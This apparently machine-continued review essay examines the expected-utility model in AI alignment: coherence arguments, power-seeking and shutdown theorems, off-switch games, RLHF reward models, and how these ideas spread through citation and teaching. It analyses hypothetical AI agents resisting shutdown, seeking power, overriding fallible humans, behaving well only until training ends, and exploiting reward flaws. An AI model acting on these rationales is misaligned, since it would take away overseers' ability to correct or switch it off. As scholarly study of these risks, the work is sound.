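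Richard Ngo replied to Grace that nobody had yet explained what it means for a real system to be an expected-utility maximizer. If the definition refers only to behaviour, Shah's construction applies and everything is a maximizer. Grace had appealed to internal preferences instead. But she suggested in a footnote that a preference is a tendency to produce actions that favour certain outcomes in a range of circumstances, which again describes behaviour.

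Ngo compared utility to the health points in a video game, where a character dies at zero. Health points are obviously related to real health, and we could prove theorems about them. But a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would be ignoring cells, tissues and metabolism, where the real problems are. He thought that researchers who reason about AI in terms of utilities make a similar mistake, because an account of goals has to deal with concepts, instincts and desires and how they work together. He said he did not know what Grace's claim meant, rather than that it was false.

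Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, answered that health points would be a great discovery if someone proved that doctors should triage as if patients had them. Ngo agreed that health points would then be useful for triage, but not for designing livers. The comparison suggests that the expected-utility model may be a good guide to which plan a system will choose once we know its goals, but not to what goals training will give it.

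### From having goals to pursuing them consistently

Shah and Grace found in their exchange that they disagreed less than they had thought. Both accepted that a system that already has some goals, perhaps weak and conflicting ones, is under some pressure to pursue them more consistently. Shah objected to an earlier step in the argument, from "this system is intelligent" to "this system has goals". He did not think it obvious that a superintelligent version of an expert system, a program that answers questions by applying rules collected from specialists, would care about anything. He had similar doubts about GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had released the year before.

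Yudkowsky has since defended the argument by pointing to how AI systems learn. He wrote that almost any reinforcement learning environment that scores later outcomes will penalize strategies that run in circles, and that natural selection has done the same to animals, which is why most animals behave in daily life as if they ranked their desires. This is a good reason to expect some coherence, and unlike the theorems it starts from something we can observe. But it relies on developers scoring systems on results. How far it applies to a given system depends on how much of its training was of this kind, and on whether the system learned to care about results outside the tasks developers scored it on.

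A later participant in the same debate imagined a class of teenagers who trade shares with pretend money. None of them cares about finishing with the most money, and all of them want the share prices to be funny numbers, so nobody would take the easy profits available everywhere. Another participant replied that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the few who traded sensibly to set the prices. Both could be right about different classes. The second outcome requires at least one student who wants the money, and a rule that students who have lost theirs can no longer affect the prices.

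Bales similarly concluded that to learn anything from the expected-utility model, researchers have to say which utility functions an AI system is likely to have. They might argue that simple functions are more likely than complicated ones, or study what current training methods produce. If these methods tend to produce long-term goals that are hard to satisfy, then the drives that Omohundro and Bostrom described become a serious possibility. But Bales noted that researchers who knew this much about a system's goals might have little further use for the theorem.

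## Theorems about power-seeking and the optimal agent they assume

Researchers who do not know an AI system's goal can still work out what it would do under each goal it might have. If most of those goals lead to the same behaviour, they can predict that behaviour. Bostrom made this claim informally in his instrumental convergence thesis. Several researchers have since tried to prove versions of it, which required them to specify exactly what kind of agent they meant.

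### An agent that uses whatever it can reach

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes a universe divided into regions and an agent that acts in every region at each step. The agent has a pool of resources, which some actions use up and others replenish, and having more resources never removes any of its available actions. It assigns a value to the final state of each region, adds up the values, and follows a possible plan with the highest total.

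Suppose the agent does not care what happens in one region, a forest. The main theorem gives conditions under which it will exploit the forest anyway. The agent must have a way of extracting resources that yields at least as much as it uses, as solar panels eventually generate the energy that went into making them. The resources must also let the agent do better in the other regions than it could without them. If both conditions hold, every optimal plan takes something from the forest.

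A further theorem covers an agent that cares about the forest, but not enough to forgo its timber. Suppose the agent can achieve a value of 10 elsewhere without timber and 13 with it, and the best and worst states of the forest differ in value by 2. A plan that takes no timber is worth at most 10 plus the forest's best value. The best plan that takes timber is worth at least 13 plus the forest's worst value, which equals 11 plus its best value. Every optimal plan therefore takes timber. If the forest's best and worst states differed by 4, the theorem would not settle whether optimal plans take timber.

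Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent wants as many bits as possible to be 1. It can burn a bit, which ruins the bit but yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip one. From almost any starting position, it burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region it does not care about. In a region it does care about, it sets some bits to 1 and burns nearly all the rest. If people live in either kind of region, the agent does not leave them alone. It would trade with them only as long as it gained more from trade than from force.

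Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved simple theorems, which they expected to seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. They wanted to make the assumptions explicit. They wrote that assuming an agent can maximize expected utility means assuming it is "more or less omniscient", and that their model cannot show when a limited agent would start to behave this way. Their agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so they can represent its death only crudely.

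The conclusion still holds if the agent falls somewhat short of optimal. In the forest example, any plan without timber scores at least 1 below the best plan, so an agent whose plans always score less than 1 below the best will also cut down trees. But the agent must still have a fixed goal for how the whole universe ends up, and know how to pursue it.

### Three outcomes against one

Some researchers had dismissed the fear of power-seeking machines as a projection of human motives. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tried to clarify the dispute by working out which actions are optimal for most goals.

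Imagine a robot that can let its owner switch it off, which leads to a single outcome, S. Or it can stay on and then choose among three outcomes, A, B and C. We do not know how much it values any of the four, so we draw their values independently from one continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, and the robot should stay on unless the best one is S:

P(staying on is optimal) = 3/4

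If staying on gives access to n outcomes, the probability that the robot stays on is n/(n + 1), whatever the shape of the reward distribution. For a thousand outcomes, that is about 99.9 percent. The robot doesn't need to fear death to stay on, because most of the outcomes it might want are available only if it stays on.

Turner and colleagues proved results of this kind for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. These have a finite number of states and actions, and the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest total reward on average. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is the discount rate, so an agent with γ close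 to 1 is patient.

They defined the power of a state as how well an optimal agent can do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total reward an optimal policy earns starting from state s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front converts the total to an amount per step. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the robot can move to any of three others and stay there has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. This power equals the probability above only because the rewards are uniform. Another distribution could change the power but not the probability.

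Since there are infinitely many reward functions, "most" also needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take any reward function, shuffle its values among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions favour each action. Four different values can be assigned to the robot's four outcomes in 24 ways. S gets the highest value in 6 of them, so staying on is optimal in the other 18. This result concerns how many goals favour an action, and it considers only goals that attach value to states, so it is not undermined by Shah's earlier demonstration that every behaviour maximizes some utility function.

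The result about shutdown applies to agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future (γ = 1). In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a "game over" screen that never changes, while staying alive leads to thousands of possible futures. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most have nothing to do with the game's score.

Gaining power is not always optimal, even in this setting. In one example from the paper, one path leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3. Yet the path to the more powerful position is optimal only a third of the time, because for most reward functions it is a detour.

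Turner and colleagues cautioned that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their work did not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. But they expected their main conclusions to generalize, and wrote that agents of the kind they studied would generally stop us from deactivating them if they could. We can see how much this forecast depends on the idealized agent by changing the assumptions behind the three-quarters figure one at a time.

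### Changing what the agent wants

Drawing the four values independently from one distribution assumes that we know nothing about the robot's goals. Engineers know more than that because, as Turner and colleagues acknowledged, they usually try to specify a good reward function. Suppose that four times out of five they build a robot that values S most when its owner wants to switch it off, and that the remaining time its goals are random. The probability of staying on falls from 75 percent to 15 percent. Or suppose the values are random but the robot always values A, B and C equally. It is then choosing between two values, and the probability is 50 percent. The robot is still a perfect maximizer in both cases.

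In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that goals are random and examines what follows. His imaginary superintelligence, Sia, assigns a value to every way the world might turn out. The values are independent, with the same average and a symmetrical spread. In any single choice between two options, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one is to seize a power station and the other is to leave it alone. A bias can appear only when there are more options, or when one choice leads to further choices.

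Gallow does find some biases. Sia often tends to keep its present desires, and it favours options that leave less to chance. To see why it favours those options, suppose the values of worlds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An option that leads to one world for certain has an expected utility with the same standard deviation. If an option leads to either of two worlds with equal probability, good and bad values partly cancel out, and the standard deviation is only √(1/2) ≈ 0.71. Because the certain option's expected utility varies more, it is more likely to be the best of several options, and also more likely to be the worst.

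Like the robot, Sia favours choices that lead to more choices. In Gallow's example, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different one tomorrow. With four prizes in all, it takes the first in only one case out of four. The same bias can work against survival. Suppose Sia can choose safety, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying and the same choice again if it survives. With random desires, Sia is more likely to play, because more of the possible plans begin that way. In the shutdown example, staying alive and having more options go together only because we set it up that way.

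In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. He calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption" and is sceptical of the argument that agents must satisfy it to avoid exploitation. He assumes less than Gallow about the agent's goals: shuffling the values among outcomes does not change the probabilities, no utility function is ruled out in advance, and the agent is not indifferent to everything.

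For Tarsney, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. If one option offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first option expands the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival roughly fits this description, since a living agent could usually do nothing and so get whatever its death would have led to.

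Most real choices are harder to rank, because taking one option means giving up something another offers. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. With a veto, the agent rules out one of them and chance picks evenly among the other three. With a boost, it raises the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 does better with the veto, which gives it an expected value of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that values only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 does better with the boost, which gives it 1/2 rather than 1/3. We therefore need to know something about how easy an agent is to please to predict which option it will choose. Tarsney proves that, for this reason, no ranking of all situations by power can predict agents' choices when we know so little about their goals.

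### Changing how the agent chooses

We can also keep the random goals and change how the robot chooses. The values in this table are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

| How the robot chooses | Probability that it stays on |
|---|---|
| Picks the best of the four outcomes | 3/4 |
| Picks the worst | 3/4 |
| Picks one of the four at random | 3/4 |
| Tosses a coin between switching off and staying on | 1/2 |
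| Knows how to reach only A and S, and picks the better | 1/2 |
| Accepts S if it is worth at least 1/2, and otherwise picks the best | 31/64, or about 0.48 |

The three-quarters figure depends on the robot treating the four outcomes alike, not on optimal choice, since a robot that always picks the worst outcome stays on as often as a perfect maximizer does. Turner and Tadepalli proved a general version of this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They call a decision-making procedure retargetable if changing a parameter, such as its reward function, can redirect it towards other outcomes. They showed that retargetability is enough to produce a tendency to seek power, in agents ranging from optimal to random.

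This is real de-idealization, because it removes the earlier theorem's least believable assumption and keeps the tendency. But the conclusion changes slightly, because a robot that picks an outcome at random does not try to stay on. If its owner blocked the way to A, B and C, it would not try to get past. To predict that a robot will resist its owner, we need to assume that, like Omohundro's chess robot, it has a goal and plans competently, though not perfectly.

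The last two rows of the table show how a robot that does plan can lack the tendency. One robot doesn't know how to reach most of its options. Turner and colleagues gave an extreme example in an appendix, where a state leads to three outcomes, but two of them each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. An optimal agent has more power in that state than in one with two easily reached outcomes, but an agent that has to learn by trial and error does better in the second state. The other robot favors S by accepting it whenever S is good enough, which engineers might build in on purpose.

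### Changing where the goal comes from

Developers choose a reward function rather than drawing one at random, train a system on it, and then use the system in situations that training did not cover. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argue that the incentive to seek power is still likely to arise under certain assumptions. They consider an agent that can avoid shutdown in a new situation. Training has not determined the rewards of the new states, so swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another new state would not change any reward the agent received in training.

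The agent can keep returning to the other state, but it enters shutdown only once. A single reward of r is worth r, but a reward of r at every step is worth r/(1 − γ), or 10r if γ is 0.9. If the agent needs two extra steps to reach the other state, this falls to 8.1r. For an impatient agent with γ = 0.5, the same delay would leave only 0.5r, less than the single reward for shutdown. The result therefore holds only if the agent is patient enough.

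If training fixes the value of S in the robot example at 0.5 and leaves A, B and C uniform between 0 and 1, the probability of staying on is 1 − 0.5³ ≈ 0.88. If developers trained the robot to accept shutdown and S is worth 0.9, the probability is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27. The probability is three-quarters again only if we can infer nothing from training about any of the four outcomes. We have to study trained systems to find out how much we can infer.

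Even this version treats the trained robot as if it had a reward function and tried to maximize it. Turner now thinks this assumption is a serious mistake. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, he had already called maximizing an objective an "unnatural or improper frame" for the kind of AI we should want. Richard Ngo had objected in a written exchange that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, and therefore irrelevant to predicting how real systems behave. Turner replied that it made sense to start with the simple case and then add the differences that matter. He later conceded that Ngo had been right and that failing to listen had made his own work much less useful.

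Like Levine, Turner now stresses that a trained system's goal need not be the reward that developers used to train it. In a footnote to a revised version of their paper, Turner and colleagues say they assume that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. They add that this assumption roughly holds in some cases, such as chess with a reward only for winning, but not in others. Turner still likes the mathematics and thinks his work with Tadepalli could apply to realistic systems. But he was reluctant to publicize it because he feared it would encourage mistaken worries about utility maximization.

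In his *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, he had used the theorem's terms to judge a 2019 exchange among well-known AI researchers. He wrote that they should have been debating the probability that seeking power is optimal, or that a system would learn to seek it. In his later essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he complained much more broadly that alignment research is partly founded on "fundamentally confused ideas". He worried that people were asking for policies in Washington on the basis of unsound arguments.

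*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues for concern about power-seeking without assuming optimal policies or counting all possible goals. It argues that very capable systems will probably learn some goals that extend well beyond their tasks and that their developers did not intend. Many such goals give a system reason to seek power. If the system expects a penalty for bad behaviour during training, it will behave well until training ends, and the high reward it earns will reinforce the goals behind its behaviour. Behaving this way requires goals, foresight and the ability to tell when training is over. The argument does not yield a figure like three-quarters, so it depends on evidence about what training produces.

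### From benefiting from power to seeking it

An agent that would benefit from power may still not pursue it. Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire because it would take too much of his time and he might fail. We can add such a drawback to the robot example by supposing that getting past its owner reduces the value of the outcome to the robot by 0.2, with values before this reduction still uniform between 0 and 1. The robot now stays on only if the best of A, B and C is originally worth at least 0.2 more than S. The probability that it stays on falls from 0.75 to about 0.55, or to about 0.27 if the reduction is 0.5. One might expect the drawbacks to be smaller for a superintelligent machine. Gallow replies that a drawback is something the agent does not want, so this expectation also assumes something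 about the machine's goals.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. The natural answer is that the action makes success more likely, but this requires a point of comparison. He considers several fixed ones, finds counterexamples to each, and concludes that we must always specify the alternative to which the action is compared. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but agents will rarely face that choice. A reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be dangerous, but many goals provide no such reason. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

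Sharadin's reply is less convincing when the agent is a perfect expected-utility maximizer. The shop might be closed, and a million dollars could pay someone to open it. A maximizer with no other concerns, like Bostrom's AI that kept checking its 32 paperclips, will want even a tiny increase in its chance of success if it gives up nothing in return. Here the dangerous conclusion does depend on exact maximization.

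*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines the theorems of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, both of Turner's papers, and the work of Krakovna and Kramar. Thorstad argues that the leading theorems face five challenges and do little to support the fear that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence. One gap is that an agent can gain power in the theorems' sense without anyone else losing it. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents tend to disempower others. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza together who are so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Tarsney thinks that when agents want different things and will not defer, one agent's power probably does reduce other agents' power at least partly, but he leaves the proof to others.

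Tarsney expects convergence to be most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. An expected-utility maximizer can hardly do better than that, whatever it wants, so the problem of ranking different kinds of power largely disappears. He thinks convergence may be relatively uninformative in a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things worth having. But he also points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be more than enough reason to worry about catastrophe.

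## What kept the model in use: methods, citation and teaching

Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that we can't predict anything about what a system will do just from knowing that it maximizes expected utility. In 2023 Elliott Thornley argued that the theorems people usually cite don't show that capable systems will be maximizers. Many alignment researchers have kept using the model anyway. They may have kept it because it works, or because so much later work depends on it that dropping it would be disruptive, which is what William Wimsatt meant by entrenchment. Researchers' methods, the claims they repeat, the way they teach newcomers and the community they belong to each suggest a plausible explanation for why the model lasted, but the evidence for these explanations is uneven.

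### Assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour, usually a person's, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. If a commuter regularly walks past one café to reach another, the method infers that the commuter finds the second café worth the extra walk.

In assistance games, a machine has to make this kind of inference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) sets out three principles from Stuart Russell. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. In the standard assistance game, the person and the robot share one utility function, which only the person knows, so both are modelled as idealized agents.

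Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised the best-known game of this kind, in which a robot can carry out a plan immediately, do nothing, or let a person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot assigns a 0.6 chance to its plan being worth 10 to the person and a 0.4 chance to its being worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and doing nothing has 0. If the person always judges correctly, they will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so letting them decide has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does best by leaving the person able to switch it off. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it maximizes expected utility, but it is unsure what it should be maximizing.

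Now suppose that the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. Waiting is then worth

0.6(1 − e) × 10 − 0.4e × 10 = 6 − 10e

If the person is wrong 40 percent of the time, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting immediately. If the person is wrong more often, the robot calculates that it does better by ignoring them. In a more general setting, Benavoli and colleagues proved that a robot always stays under the supervision of a fully rational person. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot does so only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the person wants.

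This work gives some support to the view that researchers kept the model because it was useful. They could use it to describe precisely how a maximizer might accept being switched off and to identify when the argument would fail. The work does not show that they believed people really have utility functions. Russell himself has listed difficulties with the approach, including that preferences change and are hard to infer from behaviour.

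### One number for each answer

Developers of language models have relied heavily on a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The language model gives two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, a second network called a reward model learns to give each answer a number r, so that

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The left side is the probability that a person will choose A over B. If the two numbers are equal, the probability is 1/2. If A leads by one point, it is 0.73, and if A leads by two points, it is 0.88. The developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

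*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses the model of human choice behind this formula, called Boltzmann rationality. The model assumes that a person has a utility function but makes mistakes when choosing. The probability that the person chooses option c is proportional to exp(βE[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the person gets closer to always choosing the best option. With two options and β = 1, the probability of choosing A is exp(r_A)/(exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)). Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives the reward model's formula.

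The reward model gives each answer a single number, so its ranking must be complete (any two answers can be compared) and transitive (there are no cycles). Suppose two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best fit gives all three answers the same number and predicts an even split for each pair.

The formula also can't represent a preferential gap. Suppose raters split evenly between a blunt answer and a tactful one because they can't weigh honesty against kindness. Both answers get the same score. If someone then fixes a small error in the blunt answer and its score rises by one point, the reward model predicts that 73 percent of raters will prefer it. Real raters might still split evenly, just as adding a dollar to the Fabergé egg may not settle the choice between the egg and the wedding album.

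Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the outlook behind these methods preferentist. It combines four views: that people approximately maximize a utility function, that expected-utility maximization is the standard of rationality for AI systems, that alignment with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and that alignment with many people means satisfying their combined preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think most approaches assume at least two of these views, though they don't claim that every alignment researcher accepts all four.

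Critics object to this picture of people on several grounds. Boltzmann rationality treats human errors as random, but real errors are often systematic, such as misjudging very small probabilities. Behaviour alone also can't reveal what someone wants. A shopper who picks apples over oranges may like apples and choose competently, or may like oranges and choose the opposite of what they want. Both descriptions fit the behaviour, and work by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that favouring the simpler one does not reliably rule out the absurd one. A reward that depends only on the present situation also can't easily express the wish to keep a promise, unless the description of the situation includes what the person promised.

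Some of these problems have technical remedies. Researchers can represent preferences with several numbers, or with ranges instead of exact values, so that some pairs of options remain unranked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also recommend modeling people as making sensible use of limited time and thought, which would explain many human mistakes. They grant that people are often willing to weigh everything on one scale within a narrow task. The single number then rests on what Musgrave calls a domain assumption, which may well hold for ranking summaries of an article but may be less accurate for advising someone whether to emigrate.

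### How common the assumption is

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues tried to measure how common such assumptions are. They started with four papers about training AI systems on human preferences, each with more than 1,000 citations, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. After discarding papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, they kept 94, and two co-authors read each one.

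They found that 87 percent of the papers used utility maximization, explicitly or implicitly, as part of the technical method. In 82 percent, preferences stood in for values, and 79 percent neither defined nor described values.

The raters agreed about 84 percent of the time on whether a paper used utility maximization. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, since two people who each said yes to 87 percent of papers at random would agree about 77 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.37, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Smart and colleagues report these figures and say they don't claim their survey is objective.

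The choice of papers matters more, because all four starting papers concern learning from human preferences, and papers that cite them are much more likely than average to use reward models. Smart and colleagues don't find the 87 percent surprising, since utility maximization is inherent to that method. The survey therefore shows how common the assumption is in one large branch of alignment research. It can't show how common it is among people who study the inner workings of networks, for example, or how many of the 94 papers' authors expect future AI systems to be maximizers.

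Training has also changed since the most recent papers in the sample. Levine notes that developers have added a stage that rewards a model for solving mathematical and coding problems whose answers a program can check. This reward is still a number, but it is not derived from a theory of human preferences.

### Reward and the trained system's goals

A developer can fit a reward model to people's choices without believing that the trained language model will maximize anything. Alex Turner argued this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He called an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, a reward optimizer trained to eat pizza would choose reward with no pizza over pizza with no reward. Turner thought many people expected very capable trained systems to behave this way, and he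 strongly disagreed. He argued that reward strengthens whatever computations in the network led to it, which may produce an agent that wants pizza, or one with some other habit that led it to pizza during training.

In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to training methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly after each reward and do not use a model of the world to plan ahead. A program that predicts the reward of each possible plan and carries out the highest-scoring one seeks reward by design. Critics of the essay reply that language models trained with the methods it covers also seem to pursue reward, because they sometimes exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. But training strengthens any behaviour that scored well, so it could produce this habit even in a system that does not aim for reward.

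The widespread use of reward models is well documented, but the idea that it kept people thinking of future machines as maximizers is conjecture. The word "reward" may have contributed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that AI researchers use it for several things, including how desirable a situation is in itself, a signal that helps an animal learn, and a way of specifying a goal. Someone who moves between these meanings can easily slip from "we trained it with a reward" to "it wants reward", though the ambiguity isn't evidence of how often people have made this mistake.

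### Designs that give up an axiom

Several proposals for AI systems break the axioms of the expected-utility model, which suggests that the model is not very hard to do without. Many of them address the problem of switching a machine off. Benavoli and colleagues describe results by Thornley that explain why this is difficult. An agent that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

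Incomplete preferences offer a possible way out, because an agent with a preferential gap between two futures has no reason to work for either. The agent needs a rule for choosing across such gaps. In *Why subagents?*, John Wentworth suggested that it should trade only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that this rule protects an agent from ending up with the egg minus a dollar, but can also make it miss out on a gain. Suppose it can exchange the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. Under Wentworth's rule it refuses the first exchange, because it doesn't prefer the album, so it never gets the extra dollar. Thornley's own rule, which is never to take anything worse than an option already turned down, allows both exchanges.

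Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply the idea to general-purpose assistants. Suppose an assistant earns 1 for completing an easy request and 0.4 for a hard one, and maximizes its total over time. It then has a reason to persuade its user to make easy requests. They propose an assistant whose preferences are complete only among futures with the same sequence of requests. Its preferences have gaps between futures with different sequences, so it does its best on whatever the user asks but has no consistent reason to influence the requests. They add that it is unclear how to build this into a system at scale.

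Benavoli and colleagues connected incomplete preferences to the off-switch game. Someone comparing two answers for a reward model usually has to choose one, even if the answers seem incomparable, and may choose the other when asked again later. Benavoli and colleagues proved that such a person looks irrational to a robot that assumes complete preferences. In the example above, a robot prefers to act without permission if it thinks the person is wrong more than 40 percent of the time. Designers who wrongly assume that people can compare everything could therefore weaken the robot's reason to defer to people.

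Benavoli and colleagues address the shutdown problem by giving up continuity. They rank options first by obedience to the shutdown instruction and use the value of the task only to break ties, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh disobedience. No finite penalty for evading shutdown is safe against every possible task. If a designer set the penalty at 1,000, a task worth 1,001 would still make evasion worthwhile.

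These designs show that researchers can do mathematics without the full set of axioms, which counts against the idea that they are trapped. But the designs only propose how an agent should rank futures, and developers would still need a way to train a large network to rank them that way. The method that gives each answer a single number already works, which may be why developers have kept it, though nobody has documented that they considered the alternatives and rejected them.

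### A claim and its citations

The appendix to Thornley's post is the clearest record of how the model spread through citation. It quotes fourteen papers and posts that he says make the coherence argument's opening claim, which is about dominated strategies. The oldest, Omohundro's 2007 paper on self-improving AI, contains its own derivation. A year later, in *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro attributed the result to a "remarkable" theorem of microeconomics. In 2017 Yudkowsky wrote of "a large family of coherence theorems". A wiki page then listed four of them, including the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and Cox's theorem, neither of which mentions dominated strategies.

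Readers who met only the later versions would think the claim better established than readers of the first would. A sceptic could check Omohundro's derivation line by line. A family of theorems is much harder to check, because anyone who finds that one of them assumes completeness can suppose that another does not. Some entries in the appendix plainly draw on earlier ones. Wentworth's, for example, is a list of takeaways from Yudkowsky's essay. For others, such as a post from the AI company Conjecture, the appendix shows only that similar statements appeared later, and the writers may have learned the idea from economics.

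Shah's 2018 post is also on the list. He argued against inferring dangerous AI from these theorems, but began by agreeing that anyone who departs from the theory "must be executing a dominated strategy". Critics and defenders could therefore argue for years about the theorems' implications while agreeing on their content. This may explain why so few people noticed the missing condition, though Shah denies that earlier critics had missed the problem. He regards his own objection, that a system need not have preferences at all, as the same point in plain English.

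Shah complained that Thornley was reading plain-English summaries uncharitably. Thornley replied that writers who had the complete class theorem in mind could have added a few words about complete and transitive preferences, and would probably not have cited Cox or Savage. In another reply under *There are no coherence theorems*, he defended his use of the term as standard, at least in online discussions. Another reader found completeness quite reasonable and urged him to describe a concrete situation in which a powerful, economically useful system would lack it.

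The appendix is good evidence that people repeated the claim without its conditions. It is weaker evidence that repeating it made them believe advanced AI would be a maximizer. Thornley chose the quotations because they contain the claim, so we can't use them to estimate what share of writing on AI risk relies on it.

### Learning by exercises

Yudkowsky thinks people fail to appreciate expected utility because they haven't practised with it enough. In his published conversations with Richard Ngo, he said that to understand utility as he does, people "would have to do homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe". One exercise might describe an agent, possibly human, whose choices supposedly don't fit the theory, and ask the student to find a way to pump money from it. He suggested doing this a few dozen times.

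This view of learning is fairly reasonable. Physics students also come to understand conservation of energy by using it in many problems, and few could have grasped it fully from a definition. But if the teacher chooses only exploitable agents for the exercises, students may conclude that all inconsistent agents are exploitable. One of the exercises should be an agent with incomplete preferences that follows Thornley's rule and knows what offers are coming. Students would not find a money pump that exploits the gaps in its preferences.

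Yudkowsky's remarks are poor evidence that teaching entrenched the model, because he complained that the teaching had failed. He had written *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* to get the idea across and said it "has not sufficed to teach them". He also thought expected utility was the only structure with so many theorems pointing to it, even though people had occasionally looked for alternatives. If he is right, the model has lasted because nobody has found anything as good.

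Levine's introduction for mathematicians shows how a newcomer might meet the model in 2026. Levine calls the utility maximizer "View 1" of what an agent is and gives equal space to the active predictor as "View 2". The introduction presents the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem as an example of a coherence theorem, but it states all four axioms and concludes only that preferences satisfying them can be represented by a utility function. As reasons why real agents might behave this way, Levine says that competition "may" select against agents whose inconsistencies others can exploit, and that reinforcement learning encodes an objective explicitly. The passage is much more cautious than most of the quotations in Thornley's appendix, but it doesn't mention that a capable agent might have incomplete preferences.

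The model has a stronger hold on the research problems that follow. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about working out what an agent believes from what it does. Suppose a hidden condition determines which of two treatments can work for a patient. An experimenter sets the probability of the condition to α and watches which treatment the agent picks. Treatment X cures a fraction x of patients who have the condition, and Y cures a fraction y of those who don't. An agent that wants to cure as many patients as possible will switch from Y to X when

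αx = (1 − α)y

If the agent switches at α = 1/4, it must believe that x is three times y. The method works only if the experimenter already knows the agent's utility function and the agent chooses nearly optimally. The section ends with an open problem for mathematicians, which is to extend the result to a limited number of experiments. Solving it would produce another theorem about near-optimal agents with known utility functions.

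Wimsatt would expect an assumption to become entrenched this way. But one introduction isn't enough evidence that the field usually trains people like this, and a mathematician might choose the problem simply because it is precise enough to solve.

### The community

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the people who hold such ideas. They argue that several overlapping communities have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members' interests include existential risk, effective altruism (a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible) and longtermism (the view that we should give heavy weight to the long-term future when deciding what to do now). They also examine how the community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research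 papers and prize competitions.

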